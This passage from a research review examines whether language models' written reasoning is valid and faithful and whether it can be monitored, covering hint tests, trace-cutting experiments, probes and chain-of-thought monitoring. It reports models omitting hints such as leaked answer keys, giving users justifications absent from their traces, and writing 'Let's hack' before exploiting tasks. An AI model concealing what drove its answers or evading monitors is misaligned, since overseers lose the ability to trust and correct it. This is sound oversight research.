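In 234 of the 384 traces, the wrong quantity happened to equal the right one, or the step gave the same result anyway. In another 119, a later multiplication by zero removed the error. For example, one problem required multiplying the number of mitral valves in a cheetah by the number of cells in each valve. The trace used the number of cells in a different organ, but the number of valves was zero, so the product was still zero.

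A later step can also cancel an error. In a problem about safari parks, one trace gave the total number of animals in a park as 15 instead of 6. The next quantity was 5 more than this total, and the one after that was 9 times the difference between the two. That difference is 5 whatever the total is, so the final answer was still correct.

iGSM makes such coincidences unusually common. Its quantities have only 23 possible values, and zeros spread through every multiplication, so a model that always answered 0 would be right about 15% of the time. In ordinary arithmetic, a wrong quantity would change the answer more often. The figure of 31.6% is therefore a poor guide to how often other models reach right answers through invalid steps.

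The share of correct answers with invalid traces also depends on how well the model was trained. Ye and colleagues, who introduced iGSM in 2025, reported that 76.8% of their model's solutions to 23-operation problems had both a right answer and a valid trace. At most 23.2% of its correct answers could therefore have had invalid traces, even if all its other solutions reached the right answer. Puduppully and colleagues trained a model with the same recipe, but only 39.7% of its solutions had both a right answer and a valid trace. The rise with difficulty was more robust within their study. A second run had about the same share of invalid traces on the hardest problems (32%), and training for twice as long lowered it only to 29%.

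Puduppully and colleagues say their models are too small and their problems too artificial to support direct conclusions about frontier systems. They also didn't test whether the traces were faithful, so a network that wrote the wrong letter may still have computed the right quantity.

### Traces from other problems and scrambled traces

Puduppully and colleagues trained other models on altered traces to test whether a trace has to make sense to be useful. In one experiment, they paired each problem with its own answer but a trace from an unrelated problem. The trained model correctly answered 82% of problems within the training range, though none of its traces were valid. For example, it wrote about canned peas and broth before correctly answering a question about the bones in a shark.

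This result is less surprising given that a model trained to give only the answer reached 88%. The average depends heavily on short problems, and both models solved nearly all problems with up to four operations. On problems with 15 operations, accuracy was 20% for the model trained on unrelated traces, 25% for the one trained without traces, and 99% for the one trained on valid traces. The unrelated traces apparently didn't help, and the network solved the short problems without using them.

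Each scrambled training trace had the tokens of its first part in random order and its remaining sentences intact. The model trained on these traces learned to write a scrambled block followed by readable steps, so none of its traces passed the checks.

| Training traces | Accuracy, 15 operations (%) | Accuracy, 23 operations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 98.8 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 98.5 | 60.1 |
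| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 74.9 | 27.8 |
| First 50% of sentences scrambled | 42.9 | 15.0 |
| No trace | 24.7 | 17.7 |

Scrambling 10% of the sentences made almost no difference, although it affected about 21% of the tokens because the scrambled block always ended at the end of a sentence. The block still contained the letters and numbers, and the model could use them. In one trace, the readable steps used the correct values $B = 13$ and $K = 22$, which appeared only in the scrambled block. In another, the model took the wrong number from the block and got the wrong answer.

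This suggests that written steps can store intermediate results. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) supports this view, finding that accuracy changed little when the steps contained only numbers and symbols. *State over Tokens* (2025) distinguishes reasoning tokens, which carry information from one computation to the next, from reasoning text, which is what a reader understands from the same tokens. A checker that judges steps by their meaning would reject the scrambled block, although the model needed the numbers in it.

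### Steps the question doesn't need

Ye and colleagues also noticed that their iGSM models rarely computed anything unnecessary, which they took as evidence that the models plan which quantities to compute. But the training traces contained no unnecessary steps either, so the models could have learned this by imitation. When Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces that computed every quantity in the problem, 40% of its traces for 15-operation problems were free of unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% after the usual training.

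They also changed the question without changing the rest of the problem. In training, the question always asked for the last quantity in the chain of calculations, such as the number of organs in a salt marsh. If it asks for the number of a manatee's salivary glands instead, the last two steps are unnecessary. The model tended to write such steps anyway, but it almost never computed irrelevant facts like the number of walruses. On problems with 20 operations, the share of correct answers with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%. With more irrelevant facts in the problem, it rose from 1.3% to 9.6%.

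These unnecessary steps are valid, so a checker that tests only validity should accept them. The results are evidence against treating short traces as proof of planning, but they don't rule planning out, since more than 90% of the correct answers to changed questions still had no unnecessary steps.

### Earlier results from mazes and question answering

An earlier experiment found the same decline in validity on harder problems. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Before giving a path, each model wrote out the trace of a search using A*, a standard algorithm that explores the most promising squares first. A program replayed the trace and rejected it if it contained an impossible operation, such as entering a wall. On mazes of familiar difficulty, 87.9% of correct paths had a valid trace,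 compared with only 51.8% on the hardest mazes.

One impossible operation makes a trace of hundreds of operations invalid, so longer traces will fail more often even if the error rate per operation stays the same. But length alone doesn't explain the drop. The hardest mazes needed traces about twice as long as the familiar ones, so a constant error rate would have lowered the share of valid traces only to about $0.879^2$, or 77%.

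Training on final answers could make the traces worse. After reinforcement learning that rewarded correct paths, one model's accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its correct paths with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. But a model trained on another type of maze improved its accuracy and kept about 98% of its traces valid.

Traces from unrelated problems helped much more with mazes than with iGSM. On one type of maze, a model trained on them found 83.3% of the paths, compared with 79.9% for a model trained on the right traces and 10.0% for one trained without traces. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistent traces matter more than meaningful ones. Puduppully and colleagues point out that harder iGSM problems need longer calculations, which may be why meaningful traces matter more there. That doesn't explain why an unrelated search helps so much with an ordinary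 maze.

In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) fine-tuned small models for question answering, using correct answers paired with either correct or deliberately incorrect reasoning traces. Neither kind of trace was consistently better. On questions about overlapping events, Qwen3-1.7B scored 63.9% after training on incorrect traces and 52.9% after training on correct ones. On questions from web searches, training on correct traces gave the higher score, 26.3% compared with 20.3% for incorrect ones. Training on DeepSeek-R1's long traces produced the most accurate models in most comparisons, but when 100 people rated traces for clarity, those traces received the lowest ratings.

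Subbarao Kambhampati is an author of all three studies of invalid traces, so they aren't independent. In *Position* (2025), his group argues that researchers should stop treating the tokens in these traces as a model's thoughts. The paper also discusses researchers who disagree, including a group that identified shifting voices and perspectives in the text of reasoning models and concluded that a "society of thought" explains their success. Such patterns may be real, but the iGSM results on unnecessary steps show why a pattern in the text doesn't establish what produced it.

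### Measuring which steps mattered

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, asked whether a reader can tell from the text which steps affected the outcome. They measured a step's importance by its advantage, the change it makes in the probability of success. In their main experiments, "success" means reaching the same final answer as the original trace, correct or not. They estimated the probability before and after each step by sampling 50 continuations from each prefix.

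Du and colleagues open with a long solution to a geometry problem. At step 220, the model wrote "maybe I made an error in the problem setup" and decided to check again, which had no effect on the probability of its eventual answer. At step 305, it wrote "maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A". This led it to find a sign error, and the probability rose from about 52% to about 94%. Du and colleagues say the two steps can't be told apart from the text alone, but a careful reader might have guessed that the second mattered more because it names a specific place to look.

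With 50 continuations per prefix, comparing two neighbouring prefixes can reliably detect only changes of about 28 percentage points or more. Du and colleagues therefore looked for places where the probability moved to a new level and stayed there, which let them combine the continuations from many prefixes. They called a step consequential if it was at least 95% likely to have changed the probability by more than 10 points. When they split the continuations into two halves, at least 97% of the steps selected with one half also met the test on the other. When the probability climbs gradually, the method may wrongly attribute the whole climb to one step.

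Consequential steps were rare, making up about 2% of the steps Qwen3-1.7B wrote in its ordinary mode and about 0.5% when it reasoned at length. In correct solutions, steps where the model expressed doubt or checked earlier work were among the most likely to be consequential. In incorrect solutions, the consequential step was most often the one where the model stated its final answer.

A step can be necessary and still have almost no advantage. Let $\pi$ be the probability that the generator writes a particular step next. Du and colleagues show that the difference in value between this step and the average alternative is

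$$A_{\text{alt}} = \frac{A}{1-\pi},$$

where $A$ is the ordinary advantage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a generator begins the sprint problem with "3 × 60 = 180 metres each time he goes out" 90% of the time. It then succeeds with probability 0.95, compared with 0.45 after any other first line. The average before the first line is 0.90, so the line has an advantage of only 0.05, although replacing it would lower the chance of success by 0.50. An unimportant step in this sense is one that the generator could be expected to write or make up for, which doesn't mean that the solution would work without it.

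Du and colleagues also found that when Qwen3-1.7B reasoned at length, 61% of its responses were more likely than not to reach the correct answer at every measured point, compared with 24% in its ordinary mode. They conclude that the model had effectively solved these problems before the response began. But each continuation includes more written reasoning, so a high probability at the start shows only that the model usually solves the problem, not that it could do so without writing out its reasoning.

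### Finding the important steps in the text

Du and colleagues then gave language models the question, the reference answer, the complete response and one step, and asked how much the step had changed the probability of the final answer. They scored these judges by the area under the precision-recall curve, as in the ReProbe experiments. Random guessing scores about 0.02 here, and no judge could be expected to reach the perfect score of 1, because the labels contain sampling noise. They estimated a realistic maximum, or noise ceiling, of about 0.6 by using half the continuations to predict the labels from the other half.

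Without special training, the judges did poorly. The smallest (1.7 billion parameters) was close to random guessing, and the best (27 billion) scored 0.065 on problems from five maths sets and 0.080 on a sixth.

Fine-tuning on measured probabilities helped considerably, but much more for responses with wrong answers. On those, the trained judges scored 0.28 to 0.30 on the five sets that had supplied their training data, about half the ceiling. On responses with correct answers, they scored 0.065 to 0.10. If a person inspected only the 0.5% of steps that a judge ranked highest, 55% to 60% of those steps would be consequential in the incorrect responses, close to the ceiling of about 62%. In the correct responses, only 8% to 16% would be consequential, though the ceiling is 72%.

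Some of this gap may arise because the line that states the final answer in an incorrect response is often consequential, and a judge can recognise that line without understanding the reasoning. Du and colleagues raise this possibility, and also suggest that an obvious mistake is easier to spot than the step that leads to a solution.

The pattern changed when the measure was progress towards the correct answer, which is closer to what process reward models trained on sampled continuations learn. Trained judges found this task harder overall, scoring between 0.028 and 0.092 on the five familiar sets against a ceiling of 0.60. But relative to random guessing, they did at least as well on correct responses as on incorrect ones. Larger judges also did better, so the text contained information that smaller ones missed, and a still better judge might recover more.

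Validity is a more suitable target than importance for a checker that reads text. Whether a step changed the outcome also depends on the generator, so the checker can only partly judge importance from the text. Sampling continuations measures importance more directly, but at 50 continuations per step, a 300-step trace needs about 15,000.

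## Whether the written steps show what the model computed

Sampling continuations can show that a step changed the chance of success, but not that the step describes what the network did. Step checking can't show that a trace is faithful in this sense either, for the following reason:

1. A checker that reads only text gives the same verdict on the same text, however the generator arrived at it.
2. A text can be valid and still leave out what decided the answer.
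3. A passed check therefore supports the argument on the page, but doesn't by itself show how the answer arose.

The first statement is true by definition and doesn't cover checkers that use activations. The second is a claim about language models that experiments can test. Suppose the sprint problem includes a note that a professor believes the answer is 540. The generator writes "3 × 60 = 180 metres each time he goes out" and "180 × 3 = 540 metres a week". Both lines are valid whether the generator calculated 540 or took it from the note and then wrote lines to reach it.

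In some experiments, researchers put a hint in the prompt and check whether the written steps mention it. This tests whether models omit what decided their answer. In other experiments, researchers cut or change the steps and check whether the answer changes, which tests whether it depends on the steps at all.

### Planting a hint

In a hint test, the model answers a question twice, once as it stands and once with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the experimenter counts the hint as having influenced it. The result is the rate of mention:

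$$\text{rate of mention} = \frac{\text{influenced cases in which the trace mentions the hint}}{\text{all influenced cases}}.$$

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the method to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), in which Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts. For instance, they attributed an answer to an authority or made the correct options in the worked examples follow a pattern. These features changed the models' answers, but the models rarely mentioned them in their reasoning.

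Those models had no special training in long reasoning. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested two models that had such training, using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reinforcement learning on final answers raised the rates a little, then stopped helping.

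Young extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models answered 300 exam questions from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, and 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond. The five kinds of hint written as text changed 10,276 answers. The table shows how often the models mentioned each kind of hint, under two scoring methods.

| Hint | What the prompt claims | Influenced cases | Word patterns, then three judges (%) | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge (%) |
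|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 68.6 | 35.5 |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 97.3 | 53.9 |
| Metadata | Tags attached to the question give this as the answer | 1,531 | 60.4 | 69.9 |
| Grader | The grading program expects this option | 2,829 | 80.6 | 77.7 |
| Unethical | Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 88.4 | 79.4 |
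| All five | | 10,276 | 82.6 | 69.7 |

The models mentioned rule-breaking most often and social pressure (consistency and sycophancy) least often, by the Sonnet judge's count. Young suggests that safety training may encourage models to point out rule-breaking, and that admitting deference to an expert may conflict with training to reason independently. The experiment doesn't test either explanation.

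When the models didn't mention an influence, sometimes there may have been none to report. In a sixth condition, Young only moved the wrong option to the top of the list, and the models switched to it 186 times. If most of those switches were chance changes that any second run could produce, a similar number of the 650 consistency cases may also be due to chance.

### How scoring changes the rate

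The scoring methods disagree because they count different things. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three of them to the same traces. One searches for 38 word patterns, such as "the professor suggested". Another also passes traces with no match to three language models, which vote on whether the answer depended on the hint. In the third, Claude Sonnet 4 judges every trace by that stricter standard. The overall rates were 74.4%, 82.6% and 69.7%. (The first is doubtful, since the paper's own rates by type of hint average about 82% for the patterns alone.)

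Suppose a model writes, "The professor says 1,260. Let me work it out: 180 × 7 = 1,260." The pattern search counts this as a mention, but a judge such as Sonnet may decide that the model gave its calculation, not the professor, as the reason for the answer. This disagreement was common with sycophancy hints: in 883 cases, the pattern search found a mention that Sonnet did not accept as a reason, while the reverse happened twice.

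The choice of method can also change which model looks most open. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first, at 98.9%, under the method that uses patterns and judges, but seventh, at 68.3%, under the one that uses Sonnet. *Lie to Me* describes the rankings as stable across the two methods, which is hard to reconcile with that drop. No person labelled a sample of the traces, so there is no independent standard to check either method against.

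Chen and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints that changed its answer 39% of the time. Young found a rate of 74.8% with a Sonnet judge and 94.8% with pattern matching and judges combined. Young's hints were more explicit, and the model version and judging criteria may have differed too. The experiments show that models sometimes leave out a hint that changed their answer, but they don't support a single figure for how often this happens.

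Hints towards wrong answers make influence easy to detect, but a trace supporting a wrong answer usually contains an error that a good step checker could catch. Hints towards right answers would better test whether a fully valid trace can omit what decided the answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young cites Cornish and Rogers (2025), who gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles and found that it mentioned harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. However, it's harder to establish that the model needed a helpful hint.

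### The trace and the explanation for the user

Reasoning models usually write two texts, a long trace and a shorter answer for the user. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched both for keywords related to the hint. This analysis covers 10,506 influenced cases from the same experiment, so it isn't independent evidence. The keywords appeared in both texts in 32.4% of cases, only in the trace in 55.4%, only in the answer in 0.5% and in neither in 11.8%.

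A checker that sees only the answer text would therefore miss most of the mentions. The models were not necessarily hiding them. GPT-OSS-120B never mentioned a hint in its answers, but many of those answers were a single letter. The keywords also miss paraphrases, and some of them, such as "consistent", "source" and "evaluation", appear in ordinary reasoning unrelated to a hint.

In one example, DeepSeek-R1 followed a hint on a medical question and answered that diabetic patients are less likely to get mineral deposits on a urinary catheter. Its trace contained a reason for choosing a different option. In its answer, the model explained that diabetes increases urine output, which dilutes the minerals, but this argument appeared nowhere in the trace. A checker might well accept the explanation, which contains no information about the hint.

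### Cutting and changing the trace

If a model would give the same answer without the written steps, we learn little about where the answer came from by checking them. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this with a 175-billion-parameter chat model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut off the model's written reasoning after each sentence in turn and asked for an answer each time. In a second test, another language model rewrote one sentence to include a mistake, and the original model continued from there.

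The last two columns of the table give the average share of answers that differed from the original answer. Zero would mean that the cuts or mistakes never changed the answer.

| Task | Accuracy without a trace (%) | Accuracy with a trace (%) | Change after cutting | Change after a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28 | 43 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42 | 43 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
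| MMLU | 68 | 71 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96 | 96 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The model hardly used its trace on the school science questions, but on algebra it often followed the trace even when the result made no sense. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. After the rewriting model changed 24% to 20%, the original model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

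The trace can also change answers without making them much more accurate. On LogiQA, cutting the trace changed about a quarter of the answers, but writing it raised accuracy by only one point.

Lanham and colleagues found evidence against two other ways a trace might help, apart from its stated content. Replacing the trace with rows of dots brought no gain, so the benefit doesn't seem to come simply from extra tokens giving the network more time to compute. Accuracy also stayed about the same when another model paraphrased the reasoning, which counts against the possibility that the model encodes information in its choice of words.

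These tests measure whether the written steps affect the answer, not whether they describe the model's computation. If the answer stays the same after steps are cut, the model may have already carried out those steps internally, and the text could still be an accurate report of them. Conversely, text can affect the answer even when no reader could follow it as an argument, as when the iGSM models in the previous section used numbers from a scrambled block.

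### Harder tasks and altered steps

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, asked when a wrong step changes the answer. They took correct solutions from three small models, altered one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. In the sprint problem, they might change "3 × 60 = 180" to "7 × 60 = 420". The model would then write 420 × 3 = 1,260 if it followed the altered step, but would still reach 540 if it ignored or corrected it.

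The table gives the percentage of continuations that ended in a wrong answer, with the model's ordinary accuracy on the dataset in brackets. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.9 (86.5) | 22.3 (74.8) | 40.9 (57.9) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4 (55.3) | 62.8 (40.8) | 65.5 (40.1) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1 (38.5) | 2.7 (52.4) | 16.8 (20.2) |

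Gemma almost always recovered from an altered step on GSM8K, the benchmark used in much of the research on step checkers. A checker would be right to reject the altered steps, but most of the answers would have been correct anyway. Altered steps led to wrong answers more often on harder tasks, and more often when they came early in the reasoning than late.

Jia and Mu had altered only numbers and operations on GSM8K and had inserted false statements on the other two datasets. To separate the effect of difficulty from that of the kind of error, they ran the missing combinations with Gemma. False statements on GSM8K led to wrong answers 6.5% of the time. On multi-step arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard, altered numbers led to wrong answers 64.5% of the time and false statements 18.6%. In a regression on all the Gemma data, difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation, but the arithmetic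 results show that the kind of error also matters.

Difficulty is also different from low accuracy. Llama on GSM8K and Gemma on BIG-Bench Hard have similar ordinary accuracies, 55.3% and 57.9%, but the altered steps led to wrong answers 12.4% of the time for Llama and 40.9% for Gemma. DeepSeek's distilled model was often wrong on GSM8K but still resisted the altered steps, possibly because its reasoning training had taught it to recheck its work.

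The size of the trend is uncertain too. Two people labelled a random sample and found that altered steps led to wrong answers in 24% of cases on BIG-Bench Hard, 15% on MMLU and none on GSM8K. The benchmarks rank in the same order under the automatic labels, but the gap between the two harder ones, BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU, is much smaller in the human labels. The automatic labelling program had marked some correct answers on BIG-Bench Hard as wrong.

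Within MMLU, Gemma's rate ranged from 7.5% on high-school psychology to 53.7% on "global facts". The "global facts" questions mostly test recall. A model that doesn't know a fact may simply accept a false statement in its own text, without needing the trace for any long calculation.

Jia and Mu see two problems with monitoring traces. On easy tasks, the trace doesn't determine the answer, and on hard tasks, the model may follow an error before a monitor can step in. Methods such as GRACE are less prone to the second problem because they score each step before the generator writes the next one.

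### Settling on an answer early

A model may settle on an answer while its text still reads as undecided. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for this in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. At many points in each trace, they predicted the model's eventual answer in three ways: by applying a probe to the model's activations, by making the model answer immediately, and by having Gemini 2.5 Flash read the text so far and report which option, if any, the model had committed to.

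On MMLU questions, the probe was accurate almost from the start, long before Gemini could identify the answer from the text. On GPQA Diamond, all three methods began near chance and improved as the trace went on. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference in slope between the probe's accuracy and Gemini's. For DeepSeek-R1, it was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond, where the two improved at almost the same rate. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA Diamond, so the contrast between easy and hard questions was weaker.

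When DeepSeek-R1 was asked what the term "New World Order" meant, the probe predicted one option with more than 90% confidence before the model wrote anything. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On a question about Python, the probe first predicted an answer based on an older version of the language. The prediction changed at about the point where the model wrote that the question concerned Python 3.

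The comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because the probe always picks one of four options, while Gemini could decline to choose until the text showed that the model had committed to one. An early leaning also differs from a final decision, and checking an answer that already seems right can be useful. But stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe was 95% confident saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU and kept 97% of the model's accuracy, so for most of those questions the rest of the trace made little difference to the answer.

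At least some of DeepSeek-R1's expressions of doubt reflected uncertainty inside the model. Steps in which it backtracked, reconsidered or expressed a sudden realisation were about half as common in traces where the probe's confidence was high throughout. Boppana and colleagues couldn't establish whether these steps consistently came before or after changes in the probe's prediction, so the words may follow an internal change in some cases and help to cause it in others.

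*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) cuts a reasoning trace after each step to find the point where the model's answer stops changing, then trains a probe to detect that point from the model's activations in a single pass. The probe worked across several model families. A checker could use it to identify the steps that come after that point, although those steps may still be valid.

Boppana and colleagues found that larger models settled on answers earlier on MMLU, and Lanham and colleagues had found that larger models relied less on their traces for most tasks. Both results fit the idea that a trace matters more when the model needs it to reach the answer. As models improve, the same benchmark therefore becomes less useful for studying whether their written reasoning affects their answers.

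### When the model needs the trace

The hint tests mostly cover influences that a model doesn't need to write down, since it can copy "the answer is B" without any written working. A failed hint test is therefore limited evidence against the trace. Researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, replied to the hint studies in 2025 with *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*. They argued that a reader can learn a great deal from a trace even if it fails a strict test of faithfulness.

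*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect this on hard tasks. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, information moves up through a fixed number of layers as the network computes each token. It can return to the lower layers only through a token the model has written. If a model has 60 layers, a calculation that needs 600 sequential operations can't fit into one pass, so the model must write some intermediate results into the text.

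A large model could probably do the sprint problem's two multiplications without writing anything. If so, whether it writes out the steps depends on its habit of showing its work. Korbak and colleagues distinguish this propensity to reason in writing from the necessity of doing so, and point out that most tests of faithfulness don't separate the two. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) cites experiments by Emmons and colleagues in which the tasks were difficult enough that the models had to reason in writing to solve them, and so had to reveal their reasoning.

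If a model needs its written steps to reach an answer, the text holds some information the model uses, but it may not hold everything that affected the answer. A model could write out a long calculation and still choose its starting assumption because of a hint it doesn't mention. The text could also carry information in a form that people can't read. Korbak and colleagues think current models mostly use words in their ordinary meanings because they were trained on human writing, and that further training could weaken this tendency.

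### Faithful traces and useful ones

A trace can be useful for monitoring without being faithful. A monitor is a person or program that reads traces for signs of particular behaviour, such as cheating on a test or following instructions planted in a web page. These signs only have to appear often enough, and Korbak and colleagues argue that an incomplete trace can be sufficient. They cite models that wrote "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a task.

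Suppose a model mentions a certain influence in 39% of the cases where it matters. For a single answer, silence in the trace is then poor evidence that the influence was absent. But if the same influence affects five separate answers, and the mentions are independent, the chance that at least one trace reveals it is

$$1 - (1 - 0.39)^5 \approx 0.92.$$

The same rate can therefore be too low to rely on for one answer but high enough to show a general tendency across many. This requires the traces to be independent, which is a strong assumption. If a model never mentions one kind of influence, reading more traces won't reveal it.

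Monitoring also differs from step checking. Suppose a model writes, "The leaked answer key gives 540, so I will answer 540." This may be a faithful account, and it would be very useful for monitoring. But a step checker should reject it, because the answer doesn't follow from the facts about James's sprints.

Researchers have started to measure monitorability directly. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes having a language model grade traces for legibility (whether a person can follow them) and coverage (whether they contain the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer). This takes little enough compute to repeat during development. However, an invented justification can be easy to follow and lead all the way to the answer, as DeepSeek-R1's explanation about catheters did, so high scores on both measures would not reveal the hint.

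Korbak and colleagues also suggest testing whether monitors catch misbehaviour in realistic tasks and whether changing a trace changes the outcome. They warn that a harmless-looking trace isn't strong evidence of safety on tasks where a model can do the relevant reasoning without writing it down.

Training on step scores could make monitoring harder. If a generator is rewarded for steps that look valid, it may learn to write steps that pass and omit considerations that would score poorly. Korbak and colleagues list such training among the threats to monitorability, alongside new designs that let a model reason at length without producing text. They add that supervising the steps might also lead models to reason more safely, so the trade-off is unsettled. OpenAI decided to keep graders away from the chain of thought, giving more weight to preserving what it reveals.

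None of the experiments on hints or altered traces covers the newest commercial models. In its September 2026 *Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reported lower monitorability for GPT-6 Astra than before. The company relies first on training the model to behave well and uses the trace to catch failures. With lower monitorability, a trace with no sign of a problem is weaker evidence that there was none.
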